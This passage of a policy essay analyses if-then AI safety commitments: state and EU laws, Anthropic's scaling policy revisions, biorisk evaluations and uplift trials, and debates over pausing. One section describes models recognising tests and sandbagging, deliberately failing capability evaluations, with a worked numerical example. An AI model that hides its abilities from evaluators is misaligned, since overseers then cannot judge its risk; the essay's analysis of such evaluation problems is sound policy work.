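- send the state summaries of any such assessments of their own internal use of models, normally every three months.

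Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The duty to comply turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation. The duty to justify changes partly addresses METR's old concern about opaque revisions, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes a reason.

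In SB 53, legislators defined the harm and left developers to decide which capabilities might cause it, without prescribing any pair of tripwire and mitigation. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The $1 billion threshold is far below the $10 billion and $100 billion catastrophes that Karnofsky used to choose tripwires, so the law covers smaller disasters. However, it is less specific about how to prevent them.

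Legislators also excluded risks from information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than AI models. Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2023, when it left other companies' language models out of its baseline.

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to a full if-then commitment. Companies can sign it to help show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In the passages that METR quotes, signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 to define each new safety level before training a model at the level below.

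Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must take appropriate measures before proceeding. This condition applies to development as well as release, but each company defines its own tiers and chooses its own measures. Pistillo notes that an earlier draft had called for tiers on a scale comparable across companies "where possible", which would have made it easier to see which companies had chosen lenient thresholds.

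New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that major developers must register with the state by then, publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the frameworks explain each developer's own approach to setting thresholds. New York, too, therefore lets companies choose their own tripwires.

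Legislators also reduced the penalties before the law took effect. The maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $3 million penalty would be less than 0.6 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so public embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent.

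New York could become more prescriptive. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new state office has the power to make rules. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported Governor Kathy Hochul's September 2026 statement that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Unless the state also named a capability that would trigger this requirement, it would be a mitigation without a tripwire, closer to the automatic off switch that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012.

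## How can anyone tell that the "if" has been met?

An if-then commitment depends on a yes-or-no answer, but a developer can choose a strict tripwire, test its model honestly and still not know whether the model has reached it. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that the biological weapons risk from its best model was low, and in February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's policy that month, called this the "grey zone".

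Loose wording is part of the problem. Anthropic's threshold concerns models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make a catastrophic weapon. A more exact tripwire, such as Karnofsky's 10 percent chance of success, would only partly solve this, because testers would still have to estimate that chance from safe substitutes for the real task.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons why it is hard to judge the real danger from the substitutes. Nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing laboratory work. And the test tasks only resemble the dangerous ones.

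### What a pass is worth

Passing an easy test is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than failing is that it's harmless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 models look equally risky before testing and 20 of them are dangerous, so the estimated chance that any one model is dangerous is 20 percent. All 20 dangerous models pass a biology quiz, but so do 48 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 68 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass raises the estimate only to about 29 percent. The 32 that fail are all harmless, so a fail lowers it to zero.

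The table compares that quiz with three other invented tests, again for 20 dangerous and 80 harmless models.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 20 | 48 | 29% | 0% |
| Same quiz, once nearly every model passes | 20 | 76 | 21% | 0% |
| Easy quiz that two dangerous models fail | 18 | 48 | 27% | 6% |
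| Hard, realistic trial | 16 | 4 | 80% | 5% |

In the second row a fail is still conclusive, but only four models in 100 fail. Models have also become less likely to fail real biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems were mostly below expert level on the public multiple-choice tests in early 2023 and soon approached perfect scores on most of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a harder virology test where human experts averaged 22 percent.

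A developer in the grey zone would want a test like the one in the last row, and Karnofsky intended limit evals to serve that purpose. Even that test leaves some doubt, whether the result is positive or negative.

The starting estimate matters too. Someone who thought only 2 percent of such models were dangerous would move to about 3 percent after a pass on the easy quiz, while someone who started at 20 percent would move to 29. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether the company should act. Conditional commitments were supposed to let people with different forecasts accept the same rule, but a weak test leaves their original disagreement unresolved.

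### The precaution of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. In practice, the "if" was met unless Anthropic could rule it out. The company had been able to do that for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for Opus 4 it wrote, in a statement that Epoch AI quotes, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

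One of the tests behind that decision shows how little a numerical threshold can settle. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet-only group scored 25 percent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, or 70 percent. But the margin of error on the Opus 4 group's score was 13 points either way, so the true figure could easily have been above the threshold. Every plan also contained a critical failure, which suggests that none would have worked as written. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, raised the score to 42 percent, and Anthropic kept it under the older safeguards.

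The new deployment measures included classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could get around the classifiers. For security, it put more than 100 controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Copying the large file would therefore take a thief a long time, giving staff a better chance to notice.

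These measures had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, through which about 50,000 people had access. A developer can be suitably cautious about whether the "if" has been met and still fail to carry out the "then" fully.

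Precaution also changed what Anthropic tried to find out. After Opus 4, it required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserved its expensive planning trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This was a sensible use of money, since a result for a stronger model would not have changed the safeguards. But it left outsiders with less evidence about the models they had most reason to worry about.

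OpenAI made much the same choice in July 2025. It classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The label therefore shows only that OpenAI couldn't rule out the capability. The two companies use different scales and wrote their policies separately, so their similar choices are some evidence that the difficulty comes from the tests rather than from one company's wording.

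### Looking for better evidence

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results remained ambiguous, but it didn't name the trial. The trial was probably the eight-week study by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI completed the core steps of making a virus no more often than novices without it. Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic staff members for help with design and operations, and the study's funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The identification is uncertain because Karnofsky described the results of a trial as "forthcoming" six days after the paper appeared.

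The researchers registered the study's main measure in advance, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers also chose materials that nobody could combine into anything dangerous, including a virus that doesn't cause disease.

The trial's weakness was that only nine people in the whole study finished all three core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to do so. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, as *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the trial's organizer Active Site, explains. Hong and colleagues calculated that the study would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

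The separate tasks give a more detailed picture.

| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive over several generations | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. They did no better at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 percent of the people with AI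 never uploaded a picture of their work to it.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what an average novice could do at a laboratory bench. It can't rule out that they gave some help, or that a more practiced user would have gained more. The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Together, the two results are more alarming if the main difficulty is knowing what to do than if it is manual skill.

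Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that developers rely far too much on manual skill as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One bomber doesn't show what most people could do with living cells, but the trial measured averages, and an attack needs only one unusually capable person.

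Research can reduce some of the disagreement in the grey zone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold benefit from AI.

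The harder problem is that trials are much slower than releases. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposed in a post for METR that researchers run such trials about twice a year and use the results to check the quick tests that companies run in between. Under this plan, a company would sometimes discover that a model already on sale needed stronger safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if the company can still tighten the safeguards, a condition that excludes models whose weights anyone can download. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

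### A yes, and a new uncertainty

During 2026 Anthropic came close to a definite answer on known chemical and biological weapons. In June it still wrote that it would "treat" its new model, Claude Fable 5, as having "CB-1" capabilities, its label for help with making such weapons. Later that year it went further with Mythos 5.1, judging that the model had CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize such a weapon.

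More than a year had passed since the company first applied the safeguards. If it had waited until it was confident that a model had the capability, it would have sold a series of increasingly capable models under weaker protection. This is the best argument for acting while the evidence is still unclear. It doesn't prove that Opus 4 had the capability in May 2025, since Mythos 5.1 is much stronger.

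The same uncertainty has appeared at the next threshold, "CB-2", which a model reaches when it can substitute for the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons. In June Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

Evidence has also begun to arrive from outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of people misusing its models. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the account before its release, described "chilling examples" involving developers of state-sponsored weapons. Such cases show that dangerous people think a model is worth consulting, but they are weaker evidence of capability, because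 an attacker may ask for help and get only what they could have found in a library.

### Can a model do a researcher's job?

Researchers can repeat experiments in biology, but the threshold for automated research is harder to test because it concerns whether AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk "very low" for Opus 4.6, its best model. It focused on AI research, the field it understood best, and first asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a much earlier milestone.

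Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to even an entry-level researcher. The model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6, below which Anthropic would have ruled out that equivalence. The company therefore relied on other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether the model would be more likely than not to work as a drop-in replacement for a junior colleague after three months of improvements to the surrounding tools.

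None of them thought so. They said the model had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste and couldn't manage an ambiguous task lasting a week. They estimated that it made them 30 to 700 percent more productive, with a median of 100 percent. Such a wide range suggests they were answering somewhat different questions.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no, and its argument focused on full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously long before it replaced anyone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, still found the support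 inadequate.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but since the model's release it had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The second reason is sound, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't use it, because it depends on the model having already been in use for some time.

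Later assessments reached similar conclusions, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic wrote in June that Fable 5 remained well below the level of the company's human engineers, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

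That comparison will be difficult to settle. To know whether research has doubled in speed, someone has to estimate how fast the same people would have worked without AI, and the company can't repeat the year without it to check. Researchers who write code twice as quickly may still have to wait just as long for their experiments to finish. A company could pass the mark some months before its staff agreed that it had.

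### If the model recognizes the test

All of this assumes that a model tries its best, which is less certain now that models often distinguish tests from real use.

If a model knows it is being watched, its good conduct is much weaker evidence of how it is inclined to behave. In a test of ability, a suspicious model can't fake a skill it lacks, but it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". A high score is therefore still good evidence of ability, but the low scores that developers used to rely on become doubtful.

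Suppose half of the 20 dangerous models in the invented example recognize the quiz and fail it on purpose. The models that fail are then those 10 and the 32 harmless ones that fail anyway, so the chance that a failing model is dangerous is 10 in 42, or about 24 percent. A fail used to rule out danger, but now it makes danger slightly more likely than the 20 percent chance before the test.

Nobody has shown that real models behave like this on tests of weapons knowledge, and recent models' high scores are hard to reconcile with widespread sandbagging in biology. The worry is more serious for autonomy, where developers still conclude that their models fall short of the threshold. The February Anthropic report, which addresses both test awareness and sandbagging, concludes that Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence, partly because it closely resembled earlier models that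 people had used for a long time. The report also warns that more capable models may be better at subverting evaluation, so the argument will probably weaken as models improve.

### Three criticisms of thresholds

Simeon Campos objected in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies named worrying abilities without stating how likely a catastrophe was, or how likely it would have to be before a developer stopped. Anthropic's Risk Reports now partly answer this objection, because they rate the overall danger in each category after considering the safeguards as well as the model. But the ratings are phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance to one reader and a one-in-a-million chance to another. For an attack that would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths in the first case and 10 in the second.

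Publishing numbers would be worthwhile because it would expose that disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve it. The evidence from a quiz and one inconclusive trial fits a wide range of estimates, and a company could pick a convenient figure from that range and present it as a measurement.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI went further in December 2024, arguing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and also cannot reliably forecast what future models will be able to do or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They accepted that evaluations are valuable but concluded that nobody should use them as the main way of ensuring safety.

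A developer can partly meet this objection by adding safeguards before it has proof that they are needed, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can then make that decision without knowing the most a model can do, but it still needs to know this to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a stricter rule, under which regulators would require developers to state and justify every assumption behind their evaluations. If a developer couldn't justify one, development would halt. For biology, such a developer would have had to defend its view of tacit knowledge, on which experts disagree, so the rule might often halt development when the evidence is unclear.

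The third criticism is the "retroactive" argument that AI has already met conditions people would once have set for a pause. Its author anticipates the reply that these cases are debatable, and answers that companies should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it definitely is. Anthropic followed a similar rule for biology. But if the rule applied to every danger, it would restrict nearly any capable model, because someone can always describe a way in which it might be dangerous, and the commitment would be conditional in name only. People who favor an immediate pause may be content with that, but it gives up the agreement with skeptics that made if-then commitments attractive.

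### The people who have to decide

When the evidence permits either answer, the consequences of each can influence the decision. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had felt this at Anthropic, where everyone knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, because the policy of the time would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

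His account deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer. But it also supported a change he had been urging for about a year, and the company dropped the implied commitment to pause on the day he published it. He concluded that people would assess risk more honestly if an honest answer had less serious consequences. That is plausible, but one could just as well conclude from his description that the company should keep the consequences and let someone else judge the risk.

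The record so far suggests that how a company handles doubt depends partly on how burdensome the required measures are. When Anthropic was uncertain about biology in May 2025, it chose caution, and it later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. The measures for the higher thresholds might have stopped its work for years. A company can easily say "we can't rule it out" when the result is a set of filters, but when the result is a long halt, it has a strong reason to ask first for proof, which the tests are least able to provide.

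Outside reviewers don't face the same pressure, although they depend on the company for access to much of the evidence. Anthropic's new policy requires external review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, and the company piloted such reviews before any of its models required one. METR found the miscounted survey response and published its disagreement in May, about three months after Anthropic reached its conclusion. A review at that stage can correct the public record and improve the next assessment, but the developer has already made its decision about the model.

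## Does the "then" require a company to stop on its own?

Most published commitments let a company carry on if its rivals do. The promise to pause usually appeared in the main text and the exception in a footnote or a later paragraph, so many readers remembered only the promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, but delayed its next model anyway nine months later.

A sentence like "we will delay if the protections aren't ready" can have three meanings. The company may be promising to delay regardless of what its rivals do. It may be promising to delay unless rivals press ahead without similar protections. Or it may only be describing what safety would require of the whole industry, without committing to meet that standard alone.

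The difference matters most in a close race. Suppose two companies are about to train models that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and neither can yet protect its model from thieves. One of them goes ahead. If the other has made an unconditional promise, it has to stop. If its promise has an escape clause, it can continue after taking whatever steps the clause requires. If it has only described a standard, it can continue at once, though it can't claim to meet the standard.

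### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to an unconditional promise. Its central sentence, as quoted in PC Gamer, was that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and where AI would help with the defense. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified for the exception.

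A week later, METR offered its broader exception for developers with reckless rivals, provided they first exhausted their other options and admitted that their scaling was unsafe. These conditions would have made it hard for a company to use the exception without attracting attention.

Anthropic broadened its own exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. GovAI notes that, in return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

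The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barely reflects this change. It still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, which someone who read only the summary would have taken for an unconditional promise.

The Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024 has a similar gap between its definition and its details. Karnofsky defined an if-then commitment as including a delay "if needed", with no mention of rivals. Later in the paper, he suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop following them if somebody who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models. The clause depends on who is ahead, not on how dangerous anyone's model is, so a company in second place might be able to use it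 from the start. Karnofsky hoped regulation would eventually bind everyone, which would make the clause unnecessary.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added an escape clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders can see a release, so they could dispute OpenAI's use of this clause more easily than they could dispute a claim that a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold.

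The table applies each text to the example of two companies in a close race.

| Text | Could the second company continue? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | No, unless the rival's recklessness amounts to an extreme emergency |
| METR, September 2023 | Yes, after exhausting its other options and admitting that its scaling is unsafe |
| Carnegie Endowment primer, September 2024 | Yes, if the rival is close to building a more capable model |
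| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Yes, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, once the rival has released its model, with a public acknowledgment and stronger safeguards than the rival's |

### The 2023 dispute over pausing

People argued from the beginning about whether these policies would ever make a company stop. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a post called "RSPs are pauses done right". He thought a call for an immediate pause didn't specify what would allow development to resume, while a good responsible scaling policy would state both when to stop and what had to be in place before resuming. He also expected governments to find it easier to enforce a rule that leading companies had already accepted.

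Paul Christiano, who had designed much of METR's proposal, gave it more qualified support the same month. He backed the policies because he believed they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. In his view, even very good policies would leave some of the risk. A lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce it further, but he thought this would be politically difficult and have major downsides.

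Christiano was less sure about a pause on large training runs that covered only Western countries. Companies elsewhere could continue, and chip makers would keep producing hardware, so AI might advance faster once the pause ended. This worry applies even more strongly to a company that stops alone.

Karnofsky treated the policies as a compromise, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil rejected voluntary commitments and wanted a worldwide cap on the computing power used for training. A cap that covered everyone would not need an escape clause, because no rival could lawfully exceed it.

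All of them wanted governments to act eventually, and they disagreed mainly about whether company promises would help bring that about. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, Hubinger told critics that his case for responsible scaling policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. He now considered this extremely unlikely and thought people should expect less from the policies as a result. California, New York and the European Union have rules based on company frameworks, but none of these rules sets a fixed threshold at which every developer must stop.

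That outcome supports Miotti and Wasil's doubts about voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that their own plan would have worked, since no country has adopted a cap on training. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he had seen roughly no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the implied promise to pause whenever the company can't keep the risk from its own models acceptably low. Anthropic also stopped specifying fixed lists of protections for future safety levels, which it had come to consider too rigid. For higher levels of capability, the policy now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make and leaves open how the developer would support it.

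The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table shortens both lists.

| Capability | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
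| Helping better-resourced groups make new weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for stronger attackers, probably with security against states |
| Opportunities for an AI system to commit serious sabotage | Report on the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the system will not greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
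| Automating research, or dramatically speeding it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the AI itself and insiders up to the chief executive |

For known weapons, Anthropic still commits to a particular level of protection and also expects to meet the industry standard. For automated research, it mostly promises to do certain work. It could finish all of that work and still be unable to show that the model is safe from theft by a hostile state. The industry recommendations describe a standard, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

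GovAI observes that Anthropic's policy used to begin with strict mitigations, which the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. The policy now begins with weaker mitigations, which the company will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In a race against careless rivals, a company could end up with the same safeguards under either policy, but only under the old one would it have to justify them as a departure from its own rule.

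Some other obligations became weaker too. The old policy required an "affirmative case", an argument that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 has no threshold at that level. It also moves security against theft by states into the industry recommendations. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes alone.

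### When version 3.0 still requires a delay

In an appendix, Anthropic names two situations in which it would still delay development and deployment. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
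- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily wait until it has.

Neither duty to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race and one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and it couldn't say that all its competitors were safe, even if four out of five were. People most wanted the old promise to hold in this situation, but it is also where a lone pause may achieve least, because the careless company would reach the dangerous capability anyway.

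Matching promises can fail even when every company is willing to make them. Suppose two companies each promise to delay once the other can show that its model is safe. If neither can show this yet, neither has to delay, and both can build dangerous models without breaking their promises. To avoid this, one of them has to invest in safety before it knows whether the other will. Anthropic plans to demonstrate its own safety work for this reason, but it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

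### Reports and goals in place of the promise

To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One is a Risk Report, which it promised to publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company assesses the risk that remains after mitigation and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic will acknowledge when it considers the risk from a model significant, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

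If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high, it must also describe its competitors' precautions and what it has done to encourage regulation. This preserves part of METR's 2023 escape clause, because the company doesn't have to stop but does have to put its reasons in writing and defend them.

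The first version of this system required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they would see a nearly complete version of the report. The company still made most of the judgments, and GovAI warned that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

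Outside reviewers have since examined some of these self-assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Such disagreement about the "if" is useful because the company's commitments depend on whether the threshold has been crossed.

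However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable concern about research methods. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and publish its overall judgment.

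The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They are not hard commitments. The company promised to report its failures and to try not to lower a goal simply because it couldn't reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build a method of finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. This is a more concrete result than most safety policies have produced. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and it is much easier to promise to find weaknesses in a filter than to promise to pause.

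### Changes after February 2026

Anthropic issued four more versions by July. The April update, version 3.1, made clear that the company could pause whenever it considered this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always had that freedom. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is more encouraging than saying nothing, but it doesn't oblige the company to pause.

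Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also reduces the number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted copy from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

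The threshold for automated research changed more than any other part. Anthropic had to explain what it meant for AI progress to double in speed. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. At double the pace, they would achieve two years of improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the pace, since researchers also need computing power and time for experiments.

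In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress stays steady or slows, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For instance, without AI, progress might have dropped to threefold a year as new ideas became harder to find, while AI tools kept it at the usual ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace, since two years at threefold also give a ninefold improvement. The threshold still wouldn't be met, because Anthropic wants it to mark the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend suggests that none has started.

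This is a defensible way to define a runaway, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold. The policy addresses some of that danger through a separate category for AI systems that could commit sabotage. By 2 December 2026, Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

One of Karnofsky's three main reasons for giving up the implied promise was that the company might be unable to keep it without unreasonable sacrifice. Reaching the ASL-3 standard had taken a lot of effort, and nobody yet knew how to protect a model against the most capable states. If the company had to either provide that protection or halt, it had in effect promised to stop for an unknown number of years.

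Competition made such a halt look pointless or even harmful. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study the best models or influence everyone else. The company made the same case in June 2026 when discussing a worldwide slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

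The remaining reason was that the threat of a halt made it harder for staff to judge honestly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky also thought the political conditions had changed. He wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required. Without that support, he feared that asking for too much could backfire. He had never expected only the details of the policies to change, because other large projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognizable.

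The argument from competition is reasonable for a company with several close rivals, but it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to go faster, a pause would give them the lead but also remove some of the pressure on them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much pressure it would remove.

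OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about who should decide. It argued in June that the pace of innovation should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This leaves open what a company should do before those rules exist.

### The argument about trust

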